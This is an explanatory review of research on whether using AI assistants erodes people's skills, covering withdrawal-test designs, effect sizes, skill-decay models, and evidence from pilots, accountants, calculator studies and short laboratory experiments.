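# Does relying on AI assistance erode skills? The evidence from students and professionals

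## What skill atrophy is and how researchers measure it

Skill atrophy is the decline, through lack of practice, of a skill a person already had. Medical writers usually call it deskilling. Researchers now study it mostly in connection with AI assistants. These include programs such as ChatGPT that write text and code or solve problems on request, and more specialised software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. People often do better work with these tools, but it is harder to determine whether they can still do the work without them.

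If a radiologist reads X-rays unaided for twenty years, lets software do the first reading for two, and then misses fractures she would once have caught, her skill has atrophied. If a trainee has the software from her first day and never learns to find fractures without it, her skill hasn't atrophied, because she never had it. This is never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors. If the software regularly mistakes a harmless shadow for a fracture, the trainee may keep making the same mistake after the software is gone.

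Berzin and Topol (2025) set out the three terms together in *The Lancet*, in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. Writers on medical training, such as Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) in *AI as Teammate*, now treat them as a set. The terms apply to a person and a particular skill, so one person can face more than one of these risks. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that an experienced programmer becomes a learner again when she picks up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

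Mis-skilling is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people make simulated medical diagnoses with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. When the participants continued without the AI, they made the same mistakes. Their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), used pictures of tissue in which the majority colour of the cells determined the diagnosis, so anyone could get the answer by looking. Participants classified 60 samples with the faulty AI and another 25 alone. Warning them that AI can err reduced copying of its mistakes, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked unaided throughout.

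### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning decades before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during or right after practice, and learning as the lasting change that lets someone remember a skill later and apply it in a new setting.

Skill and performance can change independently. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats made as many errors as others that never got any food. When the experimenters added food on day 11, the errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had been learning the maze all along, but their performance hadn't shown it. Performance can also improve without a matching gain in skill. Cramming usually raises scores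 in the short run, but practice spread out over time does more for lasting skill.

AI makes the problem worse, because a score earned with AI reflects both the person's ability and the tool's. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot already had the solution to every fraction problem, so a participant could type "answer?", copy the reply, and get a perfect score without knowing anything about fractions. Researchers therefore distinguish assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with AI available, from unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does a comparable task without AI.

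Performance with AI help tends to overstate how well people perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had adults solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could ask for AI help. They then used performance in the middle period to predict each person's final unassisted score. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who had not.

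Education research has often blurred the line between performance and learning. One much-cited meta-analysis pooled the results of 69 studies under the heading of "student learning". But the large benefit it reported was in academic performance and probably reflects immediate success at the task, according to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025).

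### The withdrawal test

Researchers can test for skill atrophy by taking the AI away and seeing what people can do without it. This is a withdrawal test, and a good one has five parts.

Researchers first measure each participant's baseline on a set of tasks done without AI. They then split the participants at random into two groups. One group works with AI for a while, which may mean ten minutes or a semester, and the control group spends the same time on the same kind of task without AI. Finally, both groups take the same test without AI.

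*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposed protocol for studying people who check facts with AI, uses new questions in the final test because old ones partly test memory for the answers. The test takes place some time after practice, for example 7 to 14 days, and includes checks that nobody is secretly using another AI. The baseline and final questions also have to be equally hard. One way to manage this is to rotate them, so that one participant's first set is another's last.

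Here is an example with invented numbers, on a test scored out of 100.

| | Baseline, no AI | Practice period | Final test, no AI | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 60 | works without AI | 70 | +10 |
| AI group | 60 | scores 85 with AI | 64 | +4 |
| AI group, second version | 60 | scores 85 with AI | 55 | −5 |

In the first version, the fall from 85 to 64 doesn't show that participants lost 21 points of skill, because they scored the 85 with the tool's help. Trattner calls the difference between working with and without a tool the "tool-removal cost" and warns against reading it as lost skill. Someone who multiplies more slowly without a calculator than with one may be no slower than she was before she bought it.

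The AI group's score rose from 60 to 64, so its skills did not atrophy. Practice without AI would have raised its score to 70, so the group still missed out on 6 points of learning, which is an example of never-skilling.

If the final score were 55 instead, the group would have fallen 5 points below its own starting level, which is atrophy. It would also be 15 points behind the control group, with 5 of those points lost and 10 never gained. A researcher who reported only the 15-point gap would be combining the loss with the missed gain, and one who had skipped the baseline test could not separate them. The two tests must also be equally hard. If the final test were ten points harder than the first, a true gain of 5 would look like a loss of 5.

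Trattner also recommends a control group that spends the period on something unrelated. If that group starts and finishes at 60, the AI group's 64 means that practising with AI taught people something, though less than practising without it. If the unrelated-activity group instead finishes at 55, the same score as the AI group in the second version, then using the AI did no more to maintain the skill than not practising at all.

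Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment is a real counterpart to the first version. Its 124 participants had to put six objects in order by following a set of rules. They could ask AI for the correct place of one object at a time, with a small points penalty for each request. The researchers scored people by correct objects per minute. From the first stage to the last, the group without AI improved by 1.95, the group with the higher penalty by 1.66, and the group with the lower penalty, which had the easiest access to AI, by 1.32. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap between 1.95 and 1.32 was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10, one-sided), and the lower-penalty group was slower but about as accurate as the others at the end.

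### Effect sizes

Studies score people on different scales, so researchers convert the differences into a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores in the invented example had an SD of 12 points, the 6-point gap would be an effect of 0.5 SD. The average member of the AI group would then score below roughly 69% of the control group. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are two versions of this calculation, and Hedges' g corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

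In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, former AI users solved 57% of the final problems, while the control group solved 74%. Scores varied widely within both groups, so the difference of 17 percentage points gave a d of 0.45. The same difference would have given a larger d if scores had varied less, so two studies with similar raw results can report different effect sizes.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student revises a draft, researchers often report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 70% of one group pass a test and 50% of another, the odds are 2.33 and 1, and the odds ratio is 2.33, even though the first group is only 1.4 times as likely to pass. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which direct AI feedback, compared with prompts to reflect, raised the odds of revising by a factor of 2.93.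 An odds ratio of that size would raise the rate itself by a smaller factor, from 10% to about 25%, for example, or from 50% to about 75%.

### What can pass for lost skill

A low score after AI is removed can have several causes besides missing skill. Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrate most of them, partly because the researchers found and reported flaws in their first attempt.

Lower effort can lower test scores even when skill hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same money whatever they answered and could skip any problem. In the first experiment, former AI users skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. A skipped problem gets no credit, even if the participant could have solved it. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat giving up as a harm in its own right, but it doesn't show that participants couldn't solve the problems.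 Paying for correct answers on the final test, as Wu and colleagues did, makes low effort less likely.

Surprise at the tool's removal may also have contributed to the drop. The chatbot disappeared without warning, while the control group's screen stayed the same. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI performs, what remains?* that a drop straight after such a change may partly reflect adaptation to new conditions. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a side panel too, with worked solutions everyone had already seen, and removed it at the same time as the chatbot.

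The most instructive flaw was unequal dropout. The first experiment excluded anyone who could not solve at least 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that bar by copying. The AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group lost 43 of its 163, so many of the weakest people stayed in the AI group but were removed from the control group. That alone would produce a gap on the final test. The second experiment screened people on a pretest taken before anyone had AI, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal, at about 12% and 13%. The effect on problems solved shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. The second experiment also made another fix at the same time, so nobody can say how much each fix contributed to the decrease. In longer studies, people who never return for the final test cause the same problem.

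Outside the laboratory, the tasks being compared may differ. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics of a well-known study of colonoscopy doctors objected, among other things, to a change in case mix, meaning that the patients seen before and after AI arrived differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. Similarly, Fan examined records of 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. Because the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, Fan did not attribute the gap to AI.

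Testing too soon can also mislead researchers. In a 1969 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest did worse during training than people who rested more, but had caught up by a later test, because tiredness had hidden what they had learned. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say they do not know whether the deficit would last for hours or days.

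### What each design can establish

Short experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if dropout rates stay similar, a reliable difference at the end comes from the AI condition. But these experiments are nearly useless for studying atrophy, because people don't forget fractions after fifteen minutes without practice. The experiments can detect a failure to learn during the session or a change in effort. The AI in both Wu's and Liu's experiments was also set up to give correct help, so mis-skilling was unlikely to appear.

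Random assignment is also limited because it determines only who has access to AI, and people then choose how to use it. Some choose delegation, where the AI produces the answer, while others prefer explanation-seeking use, where they ask for hints, concepts or feedback and do the task themselves. If the delegators later score worse, delegating may be the cause, or weaker or less motivated people may have chosen to delegate. Several of the experiments Fan reviewed randomised the kind of help on offer, but none randomised how people divided the thinking with the AI.

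A field trial randomly assigns students or employees to groups and follows them over weeks or months of ordinary work. The stakes are real, and the trial can include a delayed test. However, researchers have less control over the conditions. Members of the control group may use an AI of their own, which shrinks any difference between the groups, and some participants drop out. Each result also comes from one tool in one setting. According to Riva and colleagues, most of the evidence still covers minutes to weeks, which is a short time for an expert to lose a skill.

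Before-and-after records are useful for studying atrophy because they can cover years and thousands of people, including experienced professionals. But staff, patients, exams or equipment usually change in the same period, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Researchers can do better by comparing places that adopted AI at different times, provided that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is hard to check. Logs of chatbot conversations are even larger. The largest collection Fan discusses, from the AI company Anthropic, has more than four million conversations. It contains people's requests and the chatbot's responses, but no unassisted scores from before or after.

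Surveys can show how people use AI and how they think it affects them. They can also reveal associations, such as the one Riva and colleagues cite from a survey of 666 people, in which frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether AI use lowered the scores or whether people who find critical thinking hard use AI more often. Asking people whether their skills have slipped is also unreliable. Soderstrom and Bjork found that learners tend to take smooth performance during practice as proof that they have learned, and an assistant that supplies the answers makes practice much smoother.

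## Why unused skills fade, and what earlier automation did

When a tool does part of a person's work, she gets less practice. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) shows why people would choose to make less effort when they have such a tool. In one example, a physician decides how much effort to put into a diagnosis, and each extra bit of effort improves accuracy by less than the one before. If an AI tool raises her accuracy from the start, further effort adds little, so she makes less of it, and her diagnoses still improve. The model treats her skill as fixed, so it does not include atrophy. But if effort also maintains skill, her sensible decision to make less effort will slowly erode it.

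Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool to reduce effort, as when people write a shopping list instead of memorising it. According to a 2016 review by Risko and Gilbert, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, offloading helps performance at the time but weakens unaided memory and skill for whatever the person handed over. This can happen without any forgetting, because people may never take in what they expect the tool to hold. A famous 2011 study by Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up later, but other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of that finding.

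A tool can also make practice too easy. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learners down but make the learning last, such as having to recall an answer before seeing it. When an assistant supplies the answer at the first sign of trouble, the learner no longer has to try. This mostly threatens people who are still learning, so it contributes more to never-skilling than to atrophy.

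Finally, people can lose track of what they can do without a tool. Someone who always works with one gets little feedback about her unaided ability, so she has little reason to practise. Risko and Gilbert found that people often decide what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own minds. Such mistakes can hide a loss of skill until the tool is unavailable, though they don't lower skill directly.

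### A simple model of skill

Some arithmetic shows why a loss of practice could take years to become visible:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + g·p

Here S(t) is a person's skill in month t, d is the share of that skill that fades each month, p is the share of their work they do unaided, and g is the number of points that a month of full practice adds. We assume that d = 0.02 and g = 2 to keep the arithmetic easy. These values don't come from any study.

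An expert with a skill of 100 who does all her own work loses 2 points a month and gains 2, so she stays at 100. If AI takes over half of her work, she still loses 2 points in the first month but gains only 1. The monthly loss shrinks as her skill falls, and her skill eventually levels off at 50, where she loses 1 point a month and gains 1. The decline is very slow, leaving her at 97 after three months, 89 after a year, and 65 after five years.

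A short study could easily miss this gap. If scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, a randomised trial would need roughly 260 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it at three months, but only about 20 per group at one year.

The equation also applies to beginners. A trainee who starts from zero reaches about 22 after a year of full practice, but only about 11 after a year of half practice. The 11-point difference exactly equals the expert's loss over the same year, and with half practice the trainee will also level off at 50.

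The model's weakest assumption is probably that only unaided work counts as practice. If reviewing the AI's work maintained skill half as well as working unaided, the skill of the expert who hands over half her work would settle at 75 instead of 50.

### How fast skills fade without use

Research on disuse gives some idea of what d might be. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and were later retested. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their main figures. People had lost almost nothing (0.01 SD) within a day, but about 1.4 SD after more than a year. On average, accuracy fell by 1.02 SD and speed by only 0.33 SD.

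A loss of 1.4 standard deviations is very large, but only about four of the results (2%) came from gaps of more than a year. Half came from gaps of a week or less, and most of the tasks were artificial ones, such as mazes.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later version of Tatel's meta-analysis, has far more data (1,344 effects from 457 reports) but covers only skills with a physical component. Each month without use increased the loss by 0.08 SD for accuracy and 0.06 SD for speed. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

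In the skill-stock model, d is about 0.05 if a person loses half of a skill in 13 months, and about 0.10 if she loses half in 6.5 months. Both are well above the assumed 0.02. The table shows what would happen to an expert who starts at 100 and halves her practice. For each value of d, g is set so that full practice would keep her at 100.

| Monthly decay (d) | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
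|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (assumed) | 97 | 89 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 93 | 77 | 52 |
| 0.10 | 86 | 64 | 50 |

If professional skills faded at the fastest of these rates, researchers would have a fair chance of detecting the loss even in a three-month study. But these rates are for skills gained in training, and someone with twenty years of practice may well forget more slowly. On the other hand, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found more decay in more cognitively demanding tasks, and people mostly use AI for cognitive work.

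People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Tatel describes one of the early studies that showed this, in which a psychologist, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained himself over 11 days. The skill-stock model leaves out this faster relearning, so it overestimates how long the damage would last once someone went back to full practice.

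### Who decides how much practice is left

The model above takes p as given. In a workplace, p depends largely on the employer, and two recent economic models are meant to predict what an employer would choose.

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) consider an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. They measure the strength of evidence from each source in a common unit so that they can add the amounts together. The chance of catching an error is Φ(√E − 1.645), where E is the total evidence, Φ turns a point on the normal curve into a probability, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

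In one example, basic evidence that needs no special skill contributes 0.25, the staff's skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total of 8.96 gives a 91% chance of catching an error. If the checker stops working, the total drops to 2.71 and the chance to 50%.

As in the skill-stock model, staff lose a fixed share of their skill each period and gain skill through practice and training. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, and tries to minimise the combined cost of these and of missed errors. When the checker already catches nearly every error, extra human skill prevents few more, so the organisation pays for less practice and training.

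| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when checker first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated. Nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted, and the organisation bears all the consequences of every missed error. It lets the skill fade because doing so leaves it better off on average. Over the long run, including periods when the checker is down, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how often the checker fails and how bad an error would be while it is down.

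A promise to retrain people after a failure is worth less than it seems, because their skills keep fading until the training takes effect. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training for four periods. They would have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay at or above 1 until the training works.

The result assumes that people contribute evidence the checker lacks and that everyone knows when the checker has failed. It also assumes that skill and the checker are substitutes, so that a better checker makes skill less valuable. Gan and Gan show that this is true at a 5% false-alarm rate but not always at much lower rates. Some tools need an expert to interpret them, and improving such a tool could make skill more valuable.

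The other model, from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), is about people who have no skill yet. Everyone spends one period as a novice and one as an expert. Experts need routine tasks done and can either hire novices or rent machines to do them. Novices who do the tasks observe experts at work. Each novice later becomes as skilled as the best expert she met or as her own new idea allows, whichever is higher. The more routine work novices do, the more experts they meet and the more the next generation knows.

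When machines get cheaper, experts use more of them and gain immediately, while people who have not been trained yet lose out. A novice might be willing to pay for the chance to learn, but Ide assumes that novices have no savings, so their wages cannot go below zero. The market therefore automates too much entry-level work. If machines are expensive, novices and experts keep meeting often and growth stays at its highest. More automation slows growth, and enough of it erodes knowledge from one generation to the next until growth stops.

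Ide also estimates how large the effect might be, using this formula for the annual loss of growth in percentage points:

Δg = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

In this formula, g is normal growth per person (2%), a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on know-how (65%), θ measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. In the 30% case, Ide also assumes that AI gives a one-time productivity gain of 7%. The slower growth cancels out that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would be without AI.

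Ide presents this as a rough illustration. It assumes that AI at entry level only replaces people, and it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of innovation, which could easily be larger than 0.35 points and in the opposite direction. Ide considers AI advisers separately and finds that they can help experts who missed early training, but also give novices less reason to seek it.

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that a firm that cuts trainee posts keeps all the savings, while every employer in the profession shares the later shortage of experts. Lovett predicts this shortage but does not claim that any profession has reached it yet.

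### Pilots and cockpit automation

Much of this reasoning goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. She argued that automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators skilled, but still leaves them to step in when something abnormal happens. She was writing about industrial control rooms and cockpits, and reported no new experiment.

Aviation has since produced some of the best evidence. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency on instruments, had them stop flying and tested them after four months. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly.

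Airline pilots today fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of about 17,800 hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

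The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty. When they flew the arrival without autopilot or computer guidance, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot. They missed one of 48 course assignments. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised this kind of flying at least sometimes.

The pilots did much worse at working out what to do next. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer, only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have broken off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, so they had not simply forgotten which buttons to press. The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the usual alerts. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but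 12 still drifted off their altitude.

The study resembles a withdrawal test without a baseline. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day and had no earlier scores or comparison group from less automated aircraft. All 16 pilots said they had trained extensively in radio navigation, so they more likely lost the skill than never learned it, but nobody knows how good they once were. None of them had practised it recently, so the result may reflect complete disuse more than the effects of supervising a machine.

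Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. That is plausible, but inattentive people may simply make more mistakes, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Manual skills may fade more than these results imply. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), cited by Gan and Gan, studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

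### Accountants and drivers

The closest precedent for office work comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm adopted software in 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets (buildings, vehicles and equipment). The software calculated how much value each item lost per year under both accounting and tax rules, and produced finished tax reports. It worked reliably for seven years. Then the firm dropped it to simplify its systems, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

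Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of rules, because the old software had done it automatically and some of the accountants did not know it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures.

One accountant in the case had extensive experience from before the software arrived but now felt unsure how to do the task, which sounds like atrophy. Two others had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts, which is never-skilling. The software provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One said of thinking things through, "you don't need to, when they are already thought out behind the software."

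Nobody, including the managers, noticed the problem while the software was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which good results made people trust the software more, trust made them less attentive, and inattention eroded the skill they would have needed to see what was happening. The evidence for the loop comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly looking back over several years, and the researchers did not test anyone's skills. The one employee whose job was to keep the others' knowledge current also left soon after the change, so that departure explains some of the knowledge the firm lost.

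Satellite navigation is a more ordinary example. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. The retest is more interesting because it tracked change in the same people, but the sample was small and the drivers chose for themselves how much to use GPS.

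### Calculators, and which precedent fits AI

The strongest contrary evidence comes from classrooms. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses of calculator use, Hembree and Dessart (1986), which covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003), which covered 54. Both found that calculators generally helped students' arithmetic and problem-solving.

A test taken with a calculator measures assisted performance. Ellington found clear gains when students could use calculators in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, though calculator use did no harm overall. Hembree and Dessart found that average students who had used calculators alongside ordinary teaching had better paper-and-pencil skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold them back.

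Schools that brought in calculators went on teaching arithmetic and making pupils practise it, which may explain most of the difference between the calculator studies and the accounting firm. In the skill-stock model, the schools kept p high, while the firm let it fall almost to zero for the hardest parts of the job and only encouraged most of its staff to attend training. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and which precedent applies depends a good deal on whether someone makes sure that people keep practising.

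Pupils whose teachers set unaided work first and bring in AI later are in a similar position to the calculator users. Pupils who do their homework alone with a chatbot and a deadline are closer to the accountants, as are professionals whose employers expect more output because they have AI.

The tools also differ in how much of a task they can do. A calculator will divide 84 by 7, but the student still has to work out that the problem calls for division. A chatbot can take the whole problem, choose the method and write up the answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* proposes that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over composing the thought itself. The paper describes this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The cockpit studies give it some support, because the pilots were weakest at keeping track of the flight and deciding what came next, which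 the navigation computer had been doing for them.

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also teach, and trials with students have directly compared using one as a tutor with delegating work to it. The accountants' experience is a reason not to expect too much from just having explanations available, since they had them for seven years.

For professionals who hand over whole tasks, then, research on cockpits and accounting software seems a better guide than research on calculators, though it is much more limited. The calculator findings come from more than a hundred classroom studies, while the evidence of skill loss in these workplaces comes largely from interviews at a single firm and a study of 16 pilots that had no baseline.

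## Short experiments on arithmetic, reading and logic puzzles

The studies of pilots and accountants had no comparison group. Laboratory experiments with AI usually have one, but they are too short to show atrophy. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group practised with GPT-5 in a side panel and the other without it. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that some problems would come without the chatbot, but they removed it without further warning before the three final problems, which everyone did alone.

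### Fractions and reading passages

The first two experiments used fractions, from one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step ones such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how one writer would respond to the other. The results on the final problems follow, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

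| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because its exclusion rule removed weak participants mainly from the control group. The second experiment screened everyone with a pretest instead. Its gap in problems solved was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

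The smaller gap in problems solved has held up to further checks. Among people who got all three pretest problems right, those who had used AI solved 78% of the final problems, compared with 85% for the control group (p = 0.03). The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. It comes from the flawed first experiment and from the reading experiment, which had 168 people after exclusions. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped roughly 20 problems in total and the control group skipped two or three.

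The groups differed in ways other than access to AI. In the second and third experiments, the instructions urged only the control group to take their time. In the reading experiment, only the control group saw a panel of tips, such as looking for the one detail that makes an option wrong. These differences could account for part of a 6-point or 13-point gap. The fraction tests also reused a practice problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, as one of the three final problems, so they partly measured memory for a solution.

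Skipping explains at most about half of the harm. If everyone had correctly solved every problem they skipped, the gaps would have been 8, 3 and 6 points instead of 17, 6 and 13. The rest came from wrong answers, which may reflect weaker skill or less care.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just watched a chatbot finish a problem in seconds may find the same problem slow and tiring to do by hand. They have also had less chance to learn that they can solve hard problems by persisting. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either one.

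### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had mainly used the chatbot. Their answers divided them into three groups with quite different results.

| Group | People | Solved on final test | Skipped on final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
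| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, though, so these differences don't show that asking it for answers made people do worse. Those who ignored the chatbot practised without help, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher than that group. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and a similar difference could explain why people who asked for answers did badly.

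The pretest doesn't rule this out. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but three one-step problems measure ability only crudely, and willingness to work through something harder even less well. The 11-point drop from pretest to final test among people who asked for answers isn't evidence of lost skill, because two of the three final problems needed more than one step. A better study would randomly assign people to different kinds of help, as Bastani and colleagues did in a 2025 trial with high-school students.

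### Logic puzzles with a price on help

Wu and colleagues influenced how much people used AI by varying how many points they lost for using it. In their puzzle experiment, people worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again for about 8 minutes. They earned a point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked to see one object's place.

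The "AI" was a simulation, so asking it for help was more like buying a clue than talking with a chatbot. People made an average of 6.7 requests at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which made any effect of access harder to detect.

The puzzles were easy to get better at. People who never asked for help, including the whole control group, went from 2.03 correct objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last. Those who asked for help reached 3.42. Wu and colleagues predicted these final speeds from the middle phase, and for people who had used help, the predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6% of their actual speed. An assistant that gives complete solutions would probably make such predictions much less accurate.

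The researchers also wanted to know whether asking for help mattered in itself, or only when it replaced thinking. They built a Bayesian model of latent ability, meaning an ability that nobody can observe directly and that the model infers from accuracy and speed together. In simplified form, it says:

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂·Solo + noise

Here θ₁ is a person's ability in the first phase, θ₃ is her ability in the last, and δ is the change. Solo is the share of the middle phase she spent working before asking for help. People with higher ability should have more correct objects and shorter times, so the model treats both as noisy measurements of θ.

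The estimate of α₀ was 0.67, so a typical participant improved. The estimate of α₁ was −0.53, which means people who started out weaker gained more. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. One more minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times in the last phase. When Wu and colleagues replaced Solo with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost exactly zero.

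This fits the idea that replacing one's own thinking does more harm than simply asking for help, but the evidence is weak. The interval for α₂ barely excludes zero, and participants chose how long to think before asking. The model adjusts for starting ability but can't adjust for patience or interest in puzzles, which would make someone work longer alone and learn more.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in another logical reasoning task. Compared with matched people who used no AI, heavy users did worse and light users did about as well. Matching accounts for differences between the groups, but only those the researchers measured.

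### Experiments that found no harm

In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a computer game in which they clicked to intercept moving targets of different values. A planning algorithm could suggest where to click next. One group never had it, one had it only for the first eight minutes, one only for the last eight, and one throughout.

People with constant help scored about 10% better than people with none. When the group that had help only at the start lost the algorithm, its scores fell, but only to about the level of players who had practised alone for the same time. The early help seemed neither to add to what people learned nor to hold them back.

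With about 48 people per group, though, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, about 0.58 SD. The biggest effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments was 0.45 SD, so Karny and colleagues could easily have missed a harm of that size. The game also left players plenty to do, since they still had to make every click in time and caught only 70% to 80% of the targets the algorithm suggested. Karny and colleagues expect more over-reliance in tasks that depend on strategy.

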